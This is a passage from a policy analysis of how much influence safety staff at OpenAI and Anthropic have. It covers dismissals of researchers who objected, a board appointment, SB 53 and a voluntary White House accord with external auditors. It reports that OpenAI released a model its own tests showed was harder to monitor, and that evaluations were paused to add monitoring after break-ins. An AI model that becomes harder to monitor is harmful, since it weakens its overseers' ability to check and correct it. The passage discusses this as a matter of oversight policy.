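Even with stronger protection, it would be hard to prove that a company dismissed an employee for raising an objection. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, and neither can employees deciding whether to object to the next launch.

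### Whether safety staff can stop a release

Researchers who influence a company's lobbying don't necessarily control its products. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke publicly of preventing "a race into unmonitorability". Two days later, according to Koch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, although its own tests showed that the model was harder to monitor. Safety staff may win other such arguments without outsiders hearing about it, for example by getting a launch delayed or changed.

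Safety staff may have had more say over testing. After the summer's break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, MPR News reported. But pausing tests probably hurts a company less than delaying a launch, and executives who had just been publicly embarrassed could have ordered the pauses without prompting from safety staff.

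Law had a more direct role in a change to OpenAI's board. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general that required its non-profit foundation to add a director who was not also on the for-profit company's board. On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's eleven directors are also on the company's board. The agreement did not require the new director to be a safety expert. OpenAI chose Christiano during an uproar over its safety practices, the day after Coxon resigned.

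The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could give safety staff allies outside the company, because one of its four commitments, as Koch explains, is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. But the accord is voluntary. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means no court will enforce them.

New York City's bias auditors gained little standing, even though their audits were at least compulsory. The accord's auditors will be in a stronger position if companies let them see internal test results, let them talk freely to staff, and don't fire employees for answering their questions.

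### The four questions

Many researchers at frontier companies expect to be able to criticise their employers in public, and colleagues supported Coxon when he did. No law requires anyone to speak out, and the practice is older than SB 53. Curi traces it to the companies' origins as research laboratories that valued openness. There is less evidence that researchers look down on colleagues who keep quiet, and the three dismissals may lead more people to do so.

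Elite researchers gained an informal veto over some of their employers' political decisions because they were hard to replace. SB 53 gives safety staff no right to stop a release, so their employer decides whether they have any say in one. A legal agreement did create Christiano's seat on the foundation's board, which gives him a vote there but no direct control over a model.

Prestige in these companies still belongs mainly to people who make models more capable. Some of them now use that prestige to argue for safety and regulation, which may make safety work more respectable among their colleagues. Reported pay for elite researchers doesn't show whether safety staff have caught up, and a few prominent appointments don't reveal much about how often companies promote other safety staff. Companies also appear to find it easier to dismiss a safety researcher than someone whose departure would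 delay the next model, but the evidence for this is limited to three cases at one company.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their tests and added monitoring. The break-ins explain these changes better than SB 53 does, because the law's reporting rules didn't cover the break-ins.
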